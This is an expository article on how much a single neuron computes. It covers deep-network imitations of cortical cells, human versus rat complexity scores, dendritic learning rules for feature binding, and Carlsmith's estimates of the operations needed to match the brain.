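When the study came out, Segev suggested comparing neurons by the number of layers needed to imitate them. If one neuron needs seven layers and another needs nine, he told Medical Xpress (2021), the difference quantifies their relative processing power, for example between mouse and human cells. The ELM neuron makes this comparison hard to defend without conditions, because it reaches the same accuracy on the same cell with one hidden layer.

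The ELM neuron's one layer is not directly comparable with the layers of a TCN, because the ELM neuron reuses it every millisecond and feeds the result back in. Over 100 ms, a signal can pass through it 100 times. The ELM neuron could therefore be called very shallow or very deep, depending on whether one counts its layers or its computational steps. The figure of five to eight layers depends on the TCN as well as the neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review from the same group, says that depth can serve as an index of computational power only "under certain assumptions".

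The number of layers needed also depends on the accuracy required. If an AUC of 0.975 were good enough, a single hidden layer would suffice for the complete L5 cell. There is no biological reason to require 0.991 specifically. Whether the extra accuracy matters depends on how sensitive downstream cells are to millisecond differences in spike timing, which the study does not address. Ujfalussy and colleagues had explained more than 90% of a simulated L2/3 cell's voltage with one sum and one nonlinear function. The cells and inputs were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the depth is needed to capture the last few per cent of the voltage and the exact timing of spikes.

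Beniaguev and colleagues spread random spikes over the whole dendritic tree, partly to cover as many situations as possible. A living cell may receive clustered input that triggers many local spikes, in which case the random test could understate how complicated its behaviour is. Or its input may vary in only a few ways, so that a small network would be enough to predict all its responses. According to the published abstract, the trained network coped well with inputs far outside its training range. That makes it a trustworthy copy of the simulated cell, but it doesn't show which inputs a real cell receives.

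The hardest problem is that a neuron can be difficult to imitate without computing anything useful. If the modellers had made synapses fail at random, as real synapses do, no network could have predicted the failures from the input spikes. The AUC would have fallen and the neuron would have looked more complex, although the failures compute nothing. Conversely, XOR has been a famous test of computing power for decades, yet it takes at most three threshold units to imitate.

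Spieler and colleagues make a related point about their own work, that a neuron does not have to predict another neuron's output. They also tried the ELM neuron on machine learning tasks. One was to add two spoken digits encoded as spikes. The ELM neuron did this well, but the version they used had 186,000 parameters, more than three times as many as the version that matched the L5 cell. Classifying images and long texts took 150 memory units, whereas matching the cell took about 20. In their experiments, then, a network just large enough to behave like the simulated neuron was too small for these tasks, and they warn against using these tasks to draw conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

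ELSC, the Hebrew University's own brain research centre, similarly writes in *In the Spotlight* that the 2021 study illustrates the complexity potentially available to a single neuron, and that future work will have to find out which of these capabilities the brain actually uses.

### Are human neurons harder to imitate?

The same group later turned the method round. Instead of enlarging the network until it fits a neuron, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, kept the network fixed and measured how badly it fits. They used a TCN with three hidden layers of 128 units for every cell and converted its AUC into a functional complexity index (FCI):

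FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The index does not require deciding when a fit is good enough, and it can separate two neurons that would need the same number of layers.

Aizenbud and colleagues modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, with three cells per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. They ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell, about 1.4 days of activity, and kept 1,000 of these for the final test. Firing rate alone might affect how hard a neuron is to predict, so they adjusted the input until every cell fired once per second on average. They trained three networks per cell, each from different random starting weights.

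They released a preprint in 2024 and published the study in July 2026. The scores in the accompanying data release, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, give these averages:

| Cortical layer | Rat cells | Human cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| All 12 cells | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The scores of the two species do not overlap: the lowest human score is 0.31 and the highest rat score is 0.25. The average scores correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. For each real spike, the artificial network ranked about six of the 999 empty milliseconds above it in a human cell, and about three in a rat cell. The network made roughly twice as many ranking errors on human cells, but it predicted both species very well.

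The differences between layers are less certain than the difference between species. Aizenbud and colleagues report that L5 cells are the most complex in rats and L2/3 cells the most complex in humans, which would be interesting because L2/3 is especially thick in the human cortex. But each average comes from only three cells. In rats, the gap between L5 and L2/3 is 0.04 and barely significant (p = 0.048). The three networks trained on one rat L5 cell scored 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, a spread of 0.06 from random starting weights alone. The researchers use the lowest score for each cell, which makes sense if the aim is to find the best imitation, but this cannot entirely remove the effect of the starting weights.

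### Size and synapses

The human models differed from the rat models in the shape of the dendritic tree and the properties of the synapses. All the cells had the same membrane properties, and their dendrites were passive.

To isolate the effect of shape, Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses. Human cells still scored higher on average (p = 0.022), but by a smaller margin. They then compared the index with 58 measurements of each dendritic tree. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor and accounted for 74% of the variation. Adding the length of the longest stretch between two branching points raised this to 81%. The number of such stretches accounted for only 29%, so a tree with many branches isn't necessarily complex by this measure. They suggest that large trees with long inner branches let distant regions work more independently.

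With only 24 cells and 58 candidate measurements, the longer lists of predictors mean little. The preprint reports that 23 measurements explain the index completely, but a formula with 23 weights and a constant has 24 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any 24 values exactly.

The models have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse for every micrometre of dendrite, so a tree with a larger area receives more separate inputs. Larger trees may be harder to imitate partly because they have more inputs, rather than because of how they process them.

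The synapses mattered at least as much. The human ones, with values taken from Eyal and colleagues, have a larger conductance, and their NMDA channels unblock more steeply as the voltage rises. Aizenbud and colleagues tried each property separately:

| Conductance | NMDA steepness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| rat | rat | lowest |
| rat | human | slightly higher |
| human | rat | slightly higher |
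| human | human | much higher |

Their results suggest that human synapses add complexity through the combination of a steeper NMDA response and a larger conductance, although they conclude that steepness is the main reason. Steepness did little without the larger conductance. This fits how an NMDA spike works, because a steep response only helps if the synapses supply enough current to reach the steep part. On one branch of a human L2/3 model, human synapses produced a sharp jump in voltage when about 35 were active together, while rat synapses with human steepness produced no such jump with up to 50.

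The result therefore depends on a value that researchers dispute. The NMDA conductance that Eyal and colleagues fitted to human synapses is more than twice the value that Testa-Silva and colleagues used. If the lower value is right, the human scores would probably move somewhat closer to the rat scores. The choice of values also matters for the earlier study, whose rat L5 cell had NMDA channels with a steepness of 0.08 per millivolt, about the same as the 0.077 that Eyal and colleagues had fitted to human cells in 2018.

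Eyal and colleagues had also proposed a complexity index, based on their count of independent NMDA spikes. They describe it as a lower bound, because branches that are not all active together could act as many more separate units. Human cells score as more complex than rat cells on both this index and the newer one, but the two results aren't independent, since both indices rely on the same synapse values and some of the same cells.

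### How far the comparison goes

Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the network they chose. A network that is too powerful would fit every neuron and hide the differences, and one that is too weak would make simple neurons look complex. They repeated the test on some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks, and the ranking barely changed. These networks were all TCNs, and nobody seems to have checked whether human cells are also harder to imitate with a network that has memory, such as the ELM neuron.

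The scores also show that "five to eight layers" carries over poorly from one study to another. The best three-layer network for each of the 24 cells had an AUC above 0.992, higher than the 0.991 that counted as a good fit for the rat L5 cell in 2021. By that standard, three layers are enough for all the human cells in the study. This does not mean the human cells are simpler than the earlier rat cell, which had voltage-gated channels in its dendrites and received different input.

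Publicity for the 2026 paper went beyond its results. In the university press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, Steigman (2026) states that human neurons are more complex than those of other mammals, and that a single one can perform computations such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The study compared humans only with rats, and the index measures how well a network predicts spikes in response to random input, not pictures. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, repeats the comparison with other mammals but adds that the work was entirely simulated and left out some of the channels in living dendrites.

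Those missing channels include whatever produces dCaAPs and the sodium channels that Gooch and colleagues found in human L2/3 dendrites. Aizenbud and colleagues would like to add such channels, but few models of them have been checked against recordings. The effect of dCaAPs on the index is hard to predict. A response that rises and then falls gives a network one more thing to learn, but a dCaAP often stays in the dendrite without making the cell fire, and the index measures only effects on output spikes.

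## Whether a single neuron can learn such functions

In most of the models described so far, the researchers decided where the synapses went and how strong they were. Gidon and colleagues chose the strengths of pathways X and Y, and Soursou found values for XOR and AND by trial and error. Such a model can show that a neuron can compute a function if its synapses are set correctly. A real neuron would also have to find those settings through synaptic plasticity, strengthening and weakening its synapses using only the information that reaches them.

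### Settings found by calculation

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) introduces TwinProp, a method that searches for such settings using a deep network that imitates a detailed model of a rat L5 cell. The network lets a computer calculate how a small change in any synapse would alter the error, and adjust the strengths and positions of the synapses to reduce it. After this training, the model cell solved XOR and parity for ten inputs, and it classified images and sounds much better than a point neuron did. Excitatory synapses on monotonic branches can't compute XOR or parity, so the trained cell must use inhibition, inputs that signal "off" as well as "on", or some other way for added input to reduce its output.

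Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, used a much simpler model, an artificial network shaped like a dendritic tree, in which nearly every unit receives two inputs and passes its result towards the soma. A tree for an image of 1,024 pixels has ten layers and 2,047 adjustable parameters. They also tried neurons with up to 32 such trees, each receiving the whole image, to represent an axon that makes several synapses on the same cell.

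The neuron was trained to tell apart two classes of image from each of seven collections. The pair chosen from each collection was the one that a linear classifier, standing in for a point neuron, separated least accurately. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | 32 trees | Fully connected network the size of 32 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
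| Clothing | 67.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| Handwritten letters | 58.2% | 85.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Japanese characters | 67.9% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| Cats and dogs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| House numbers | 51.9% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Postal digits | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

A single tree beat the linear classifier on every task except the postal digits, where the difference was not significant. Repeating the inputs improved performance on all seven tasks. But the linear classifier calculates its weights from averages and correlations instead of directly minimizing mistakes, so another linear method might have narrowed the gap. Shuffling the pixels generally lowered the trees' scores, so it matters which inputs meet on a branch. The 32 copies of each input also far exceed the estimate Jones and Kording cite of about four synapses from one axon onto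 one neuron.

These scores come from the preprint. In the 2021 journal version, listed under a new title in Jones's *Publications*, Jones and Kording ask whether a single neuron might "solve interesting machine learning problems". Judging by these scores, it can solve some, if something outside the neuron finds the weights. Here a computer did so by ordinary gradient training, which calculates the correct change for each weight from the state of the entire network. It could also make any weight negative, including those that represent connections between adjacent pieces of dendrite. Jones and Kording acknowledge that in a real dendrite those connections can only be positive.

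### Which branch should change?

The feature binding function, (A and B) or (C and D), shows what a neuron would have to learn on its own. In the earlier example of two bars, the cell should fire for the complete bars AB and CD but not for the mixtures AD and CB. Each input has a synapse on each of the cell's two branches. A branch spikes if the strengths of its active synapses add up to at least 2, and the cell fires if either branch spikes.

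AB and CD must each make a different branch spike, because each branch is a threshold unit, and no threshold unit can accept both complete bars and reject both mixtures. So A and B must both become strong on one branch, and C and D on the other.

Now suppose the synapses start with these strengths:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Branch 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

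The cell fires for all four stimuli. Under a simple learning rule, every active synapse gains 0.1 when the cell fires correctly and loses 0.1 when it fires by mistake. If the cell receives AB, CD, AD and CB in turn, A's synapses on both branches gain 0.1 from AB and lose 0.1 from AD. The same happens to the other three inputs, so all eight synapses return to their starting strengths after each round.

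Smaller steps would not remove the underlying problem, because the rule uses only the soma's output and so changes A's two synapses by the same amount. The gap of 0.2 between them never widens. At best, the rule could find a setting that relies on the small initial differences, and a little noise would upset it.

A second rule makes the same changes, but only on branches that spiked. After two rounds it produces this:

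| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Branch 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The cell now fires for AB and CD and stays silent for both mixtures. Branch 1 started out slightly better at detecting AB, and the rule increased that advantage. The rule would fail if the two branches started out identical, because they would always spike and change together.

To learn this function, then, a synapse needs information about its own activity, its branch's response, and whether the cell's output was right. The published rules differ mainly in how the synapse gets the last two.

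### A perceptron with dendrites

In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Toviah Moldwin and Idan Segev trained a detailed model of a rat L5 cell with a rule that doesn't depend on which branch a synapse is on. The rule strengthens every active synapse when the cell should have fired but didn't, and weakens every active synapse, though never below zero, when the cell fired but shouldn't have. Synapses don't change after a correct answer.

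A synapse can detect its own activity from the glutamate it receives, and the cell's firing from the backpropagating spike. These signals don't indicate whether the cell should have fired, so that information has to come from outside.

The task was to sort random patterns, each with 200 of the cell's 1,000 excitatory synapses active, into those that should make the cell fire and those that should not. With 1,000 patterns, a point neuron with only positive weights scored 100%, and so did the L5 model when all its synapses were on the basal dendrites. With 2,000 patterns, the point neuron scored 77%, while the L5 model scored 75% with its synapses on the basal dendrites, 70.5% with them spread over the whole tree and 55.8% with them on the apical tuft.

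The tuft did poorly because its synapses saturate. The rule raised their conductances far beyond the biological range, but a synapse can't push the local voltage past its reversal potential, and most of that voltage is lost on the way to the soma. When Moldwin and Segev replaced the synapses with ones that deliver a fixed current, the tuft's score rose to 74.5%.

A real neuron could therefore learn much as a perceptron does, despite its complicated dendrites. But with this rule the dendrites gave it no advantage over a point neuron, and the experiment did not include XOR or feature binding.

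### Sending the soma's error back to the branch

Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn (2016), in *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites*, derived a rule that does take account of the branches. Their model neuron has 20 branches, each of which can produce NMDA spikes lasting 50 ms. In outline, the change in a synapse is proportional to

reward × soma × dendrite × input

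The input factor is the voltage change the synapse produced. The dendritic factor measures how much that input helped trigger an NMDA spike on its branch. The somatic factor compares the cell's actual firing with the rate expected if this branch had produced no NMDA spike. The reward factor, a chemical signal that arrives after the stimulus, is the same for every synapse.

When the cell fires by mistake, the rule weakens the synapses that helped to trigger a recent NMDA spike and largely spares those on branches that stayed quiet. If the cell wrongly stays silent, the rule strengthens synapses that could have triggered an NMDA spike. In the simulations, a correct answer cancelled the reward factor, so the synapses changed only after mistakes.

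This is a form of backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, which sends an error backwards from the output to the hidden units. Synapses between two cells carry signals in only one direction, so it is hard to see how a network of neurons could do this. Within one neuron, however, voltage does travel back from the soma to the branches.

It is less clear whether a synapse can detect all four factors. It can detect its own input from glutamate, and an NMDA spike from a long depolarization with a rapid rise in calcium. To detect the somatic factor, it must distinguish the soma's voltage from the voltage generated on its own branch. Schiess and colleagues suggest that it could use the local sodium concentration, which rises with synaptic input but not with voltage arriving from the soma. They assume that synapses have evolved machinery to do this.

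They tested the rule on feature binding with two shapes and two colours. Twenty-five input fibres represented each feature, firing 40 times per second when it was present and 5 times when it was absent. The neuron learned the correct responses, though it failed in some runs. It did not learn the task with a simpler, widely studied rule that uses only reward and the relative timing of two spikes, whether that rule paired the input with spikes in the soma or in the dendrite.

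Schiess and colleagues also trained the neuron to sort four fixed input patterns. The simpler rule did better on this task when they switched off the NMDA spikes. Nonlinear branches can therefore make learning harder if the rule doesn't account for them, because a small change in one synapse can create or eliminate a spike on its branch.

Schiess and colleagues call XOR equivalent to feature binding. This is true for their inputs, in which "not x₁" and "not x₂" each have their own excitatory signal. If the neuron received only x₁ and x₂, it would also have to learn where to place inhibition.

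### A rule built from time and voltage

Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, started from a detailed model of a mouse L2/3 cell with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses placed at random. They calculated how much a small change in each synapse would alter the voltage at the soma when the cell fires. The exact effect depends on activity throughout the dendritic tree, and that information isn't available at any single synapse. But two local quantities accounted for about 90% of the variance in the effect. These were how long before the output spike the synapse was active, and the voltage on its stretch of dendrite at the time of the spike.

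The resulting rule is

Δw = −α × E × K(Δt, v)

where α sets the speed of learning, Δt is that delay, v is the local voltage, and K is the estimated influence of the synapse on the soma. E is the cell's recent average error on the current pattern, negative if the cell should fire and positive if it shouldn't. The voltage v carries the information about the branch, because it is high when many neighbouring synapses are active. For excitatory synapses, K peaks between about −40 and −30 mV, where NMDA channels respond strongly to a little extra input.

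A synapse could plausibly detect Δt and v, with the backpropagating spike marking when the cell fires. E comes from an unspecified "supervisor", which also depolarizes the soma during patterns that should make the cell fire. This is a large assumption because the supervisor must have the correct answer for every pattern, although in one version the cell's own spikes supply the running average and the supervisor provides only a yes-or-no signal. *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* describes a more concrete possibility, in which other neurons act as the teacher through synapses on the soma and the dendrite learns to predict the firing they cause.

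Bicknell and Häusser compared three versions of the cell. The first had normal NMDA channels. The second, the "passive" version, had NMDA channels that did not respond to voltage, so its branches could only saturate. The third was a point neuron, with all its synapses on the soma. Each input was a pair of features, such as a colour and a shape, with either two or seven options for each.

| Task and input | NMDA | Passive | Point neuron |
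|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 features, coded by firing rate | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| 7 × 7 features, coded by firing rate | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| 7 × 7 features, coded by timed bursts | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| 7 × 7 features, timed bursts within 75 ms | 80% | 77% | 67% |

When Bicknell and Häusser removed the voltage from the learning rule, the score on the 2 × 2 feature-binding task fell from 81% to 56% with NMDA channels and from 78% to 55% without them. This matches the worked example, in which learning at a synapse must depend on how its own branch responded.

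The 81% needs to be interpreted with care, though, because a threshold unit that fires for only one of the two correct combinations gets three of the four right, or 75%. The point neuron, which reached 53% under this learning rule, could therefore have done better. The trained cells themselves provide better evidence that the dendrites contributed. On the basal dendrites of the NMDA version, the features of a correct pair had strong synapses on the same branches, and their combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects by more than it did for incorrect pairs.

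The same rule produced the opposite arrangement on the apical dendrites, where the branches saturated and the features of a correct pair ended up on different branches. Cazé and colleagues had described both solutions for neurons with fixed wiring, and this model reached them by changing only synaptic strengths.

Dendrites gave little advantage when each input arrived as a burst at its own fixed time. The point neuron did almost as well as the others by learning to make the voltages from correct pairs peak together at the soma and those from incorrect pairs peak at different times. The dendrites helped noticeably only when the bursts had to fit into a short period.

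### Learning from dopamine and calcium

The supervisor is the least biologically realistic part of that rule. Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025), in *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, replaced it with dopamine, a chemical that signals reward. They modelled a projection neuron from the striatum, a deep brain region that helps link actions with their outcomes. Clustered input to the neuron's dendrites can trigger plateau potentials, long depolarizations sustained by NMDA channels.

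The neuron receives a stimulus lasting 20 ms. If it fires, it receives dopamine feedback 300 ms later, a peak if firing was correct and a pause if it was not. After a peak, a synapse strengthens if the calcium that entered through its NMDA channels was within a certain range. After a pause, it weakens in proportion to the calcium that entered through another type of channel. The calcium at a synapse reflects how strongly the area around it responded. Experiments support these roles for calcium and dopamine at such synapses.

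The range also shifts with experience, which keeps strong synapses from growing without limit. Without this shift, the neuron could not learn to tell the correct combinations from the incorrect ones. The neuron gets no feedback when it stays silent, so Khodadadi and colleagues made it fire at first by adding synapses that were active for every stimulus.

They tried 31 ways of distributing four features over two dendrites, with the synapses for each feature already clustered. The neuron learned feature binding in all 18 arrangements where neither dendrite received more than three features. When at least one dendrite received all four, it succeeded in only 5 of 13, or 7 of 13 if inhibitory synapses could also change. A dendrite with all four features has to become selective for one pair, but often it lost its response to both pairs or learned the one that the other dendrite had already learned.

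Learning was harder still when Khodadadi and colleagues scattered the synapses randomly over 30 dendrites. They assumed, somewhat speculatively, that glutamate spilling out of active synapses could affect a whole branch. Even with plastic inhibition, 22 of 31 neurons scored about 75%, typically by learning only one of the two correct combinations, and only 5 came close to 100%. So this rule's success depends heavily on something else having already put the right synapses near each other.

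Dopamine has another weakness as a teaching signal. In MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the neuroscientist Harnett calls learning from such chemicals inefficient because every neuron and synapse gets the same signal. Local calcium in the striatal model determines which synapses of one cell should respond to the signal, but in a brain, most of the neurons receiving it would have had little to do with the success or failure.

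### Learning with a spike that shrinks

All these rules increase output by strengthening active excitatory synapses. Above the threshold of a dCaAP, however, stronger input makes the spike smaller. By the average curve from the human recordings, a pathway that supplies 1.1 times the rheobase current evokes a spike at 77% of its full height. If learning made the pathway 50% stronger, the spike would fall to 19%. A synapse would therefore have to weaken to produce a larger spike, and the learning rule would have to depend on which side of the peak the dendrite was on. The local voltage could indicate the side, but K would have to change sign depending on that voltage.

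Bicknell and Häusser suggest training a detailed model of a cell that has this response, to find out whether the response is useful for anything besides XOR.

### Plasticity on single branches in living animals

Under these rules, learning should change only some of a neuron's branches, and studies of living mice offer some support for this. In *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (2025), researchers imaged dendrites in a brain region involved in memory for places. When mice formed two memories close together in time, the memories activated overlapping stretches of dendrite, where new spines tended to appear. The calcium images did not entirely rule out that the whole neuron had become active again, though the researchers think this unlikely.

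New spines also tend to form near others. About a third of those that appear early in learning are in clusters, mostly pairs, according to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* describes an earlier finding that learning to fear a stimulus removes spines in the frontal cortex of mice, and that unlearning the fear creates new ones very close to the lost ones. Clusters could group related inputs, as feature binding requires, but these findings don't show what the neighbouring synapses represent.

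Dendritic learning can extend beyond a single branch. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* (2024) tracked calcium spikes across the whole apical tuft of L5 cells while mice learned to distinguish two directions of whisker movement. Training with rewards made the tufts more selective, but repeated exposure to the movements alone did not. The tufts became equally selective for both directions even though only one was rewarded, so reward did not simply strengthen responses to the rewarded direction.

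Experiments have also found a form of plasticity that depends on dendritic calcium spikes. According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, it can change synapses that were active up to five seconds before or after the spike. Real synapses can therefore respond to events in the dendrite, as most of the proposed rules require. In August 2026, Scientific American reported on a study that found the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently of the cell body, though the study did not address learning.

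None of these experiments shows a neuron learning XOR. Khodadadi and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it is not known whether single neurons solve feature binding or any other task that is not linearly separable. XOR is one such task. A convincing demonstration would need to show that a cell responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, and that it did not do so before training. It would also have to rule out that other neurons had learned the function and the cell was only relaying their output.

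Bicknell and Häusser propose a feature-binding experiment that would partly test whether a single neuron can learn such functions. Researchers would train animals to recognize particular combinations of features, look for L2/3 cells that become selective for them, and image those cells' branches. If their learning rule is right, a correct combination should produce strong calcium signals in a few basal branches, and an incorrect one should produce weaker signals in many.

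## How many artificial units one neuron is worth

The number of artificial units one neuron is worth depends on whether one counts the functions the neuron can compute, the parameters a network needs to match it, or the arithmetic a computer must do to run that network.

### Counting functions

A cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active is worth one threshold unit, however elaborate its dendrites are. A cell that computes XOR is worth two, as in the two-unit network described earlier. A cell that computes the feature binding function is also worth two, because one hidden unit can detect C with D and an output unit can combine that result with the other inputs. A neuron with m thresholded branches can compute no more than a network of m + 1 threshold units, one for each branch and one for the soma.

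A response that rises and then falls has a fixed exchange rate too. Take a unit with the activation function

f(s) = max(0, 1 − |s − 1|)

which is 0 when s is 0, climbs to 1 when s is 1, and is back at 0 when s reaches 2. With s = x₁ + x₂, this unit computes XOR. Ordinary units that turn negative totals into zero can reproduce the whole curve for positive s:

f(s) = max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1) + max(0, s − 2)

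Three units are enough however many inputs feed into s, so a single hump like this one never saves more than two units.

A response that rose and fell over and over would be worth far more. If s is the number of active inputs, the function

y = (1 − cos πs) / 2

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. One such unit computes parity over n inputs, for which the usual network has n hidden threshold units. None of the dendritic recordings described earlier looks like that.

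Counting functions also doesn't show how much of a cell's behaviour the extra units explain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that the 2003 two-layer model explained 94% of the variance in the simulated cell's output. A single-layer network explained 82%, so several dozen extra units added 12 percentage points.

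A neuron may also be worth fewer units than it has branches. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) describes modelling by Wybo and others in which pyramidal neurons had substantially fewer functional subunits than branches, and inhibition could change the number of subunits. One neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted recalled an estimate of about five subunits per cell.

### Counting parameters

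Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, spread over ten branches with ten synapses each. It needs one weight for each synapse and one for each branch's influence on the soma:

10 × 10 + 10 = 110

An artificial network with ten hidden units, each connected to all 100 inputs, needs many more:

10 × 100 + 10 = 1,010

(Both counts leave out thresholds.) For the price of the fully connected network, one could have nine of these neurons.

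The neuron is cheaper because it has fewer connections, and this limits what it can compute. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have one synapse each, on different branches, and the other 98 inputs stay fixed. Since x₁ is either 0 or 1, its branch can produce only two outputs. Whatever the branch's response looks like, those two outputs fit the formula a + bx₁. The other branch's outputs fit c + dx₂ in the same way. The soma therefore compares

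a + c + bx₁ + dx₂

with its threshold, which makes the whole cell a threshold unit as far as these two inputs are concerned. It can't compute XOR on them, even if both branches produce dCaAPs.

Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 inputs share a branch, so the neuron cannot compute XOR on the other 91%. In the fully connected network, every hidden unit receives both inputs in every pair.

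Which inputs are grouped together therefore matters a great deal. There are about 6.5 × 10⁸⁵ ways to divide 100 inputs into ten groups of ten, so specifying one takes 285 bits, or nearly three bits per synapse that the count of 110 leaves out. A neuron that can move its synapses can also store what it has learned in its wiring. Makarov and colleagues cite 2001 work by Poirazi and Mel in which nonlinear branches and rewiring together raised a model neuron's storage capacity about tenfold. If the neuron can't rewire, its sparse wiring is mostly a restriction.

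### Counting operations

Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does. He measured it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

Dario Amodei, at that time a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested an argument that dendrites add little to the bill. Take a point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, and allow 10 operations for the function. The total is 1,010 operations, which matches the number of weights above only by coincidence. Now divide the inputs among ten subunits:

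10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

The neuron with dendrites takes 11% more computation than the point neuron. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more subunits than inputs, so even one with the maximum number of subunits takes only about 11 times as much computation as the point neuron.

This holds if the computer updates every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate requires less computation because it counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the whole brain.

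By this count, dendrites could add a lot of computation after all. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each active once a second, receives an average of one spike per millisecond, and processing that spike might take a single operation. If 100 subunits also had to be updated every millisecond, that would take at least 100 more operations per millisecond.

The highest figure came from the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a rat L5 cell. Carlsmith counted the multiplications that its seven layers perform for every millisecond of simulated time:

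first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

He rounded the sum up to 10 million and counted one addition for each multiplication, which gives 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, or 20,000 times the top of his synapse-based range.

The later ELM neuron models the same cell with about 8,000 parameters, which gives a rough idea of how much computation it needs. In the seven-layer network, each weight takes part in about one multiplication per millisecond. If the same is true of the ELM neuron, it needs about 16,000 operations per millisecond, or 1.6 × 10⁷ per second. A brain's worth of them would need 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Using the ELM neuron lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000, but the result is still 16 times the top of the synapse-based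 range.

| Model used for every neuron | Operations per second for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 10¹⁵ |
| One compartment with detailed ion channels | 10¹⁷ |
| ELM neuron with branches (estimated from its size) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Seven-layer imitation network | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed compartmental model of an L5 cell | perhaps 10²⁴ |

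Some of the seven-layer network's computation is unnecessary because most of its inputs are zero at any given moment. Even the busiest input in the study came to about 16 spikes per millisecond. A program that skipped the zeros would need about 72,000 additions for the first layer instead of 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers would need as much computation as before, so the total would fall by a factor of only 2.6. Multiplying by 10¹¹ also treats every neuron as a large L5 cell, although most neurons in the human brain are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum.

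Carlsmith called the imitation result suggestive but gave it little weight because it came from a single study, unpublished at the time, and required very precise predictions of voltage and spike timing. It also seemed likely that a smaller network could do the same job, which the ELM neuron has since confirmed. But he also cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the soma. Spikes use energy, so the cell presumably benefits from producing so many in its dendrites.

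Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. These are his own estimates, formed after talking to more than 30 experts who disagreed with one another. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten of them would supply his middle estimate of 10¹⁵, whereas running the seven-layer networks would take 20 million.

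### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

The bottom row of the table is the least certain. Carlsmith derived it from a remark by Beniaguev and colleagues that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it imitated. Nearly all of the simulation's computation goes into values that the comparison doesn't use. The simulation solves for the voltage and channel states in each of 639 compartments, but only the voltage at the soma, one number per millisecond, is compared with the network's output.

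A network that predicts every spike of a neuron may do far more computation than the neuron's task requires. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

His clearest biological example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. The electrical events in its dendrites and cell body are complicated, but researchers think that together they perform a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could perform these operations directly, without simulating the membrane.

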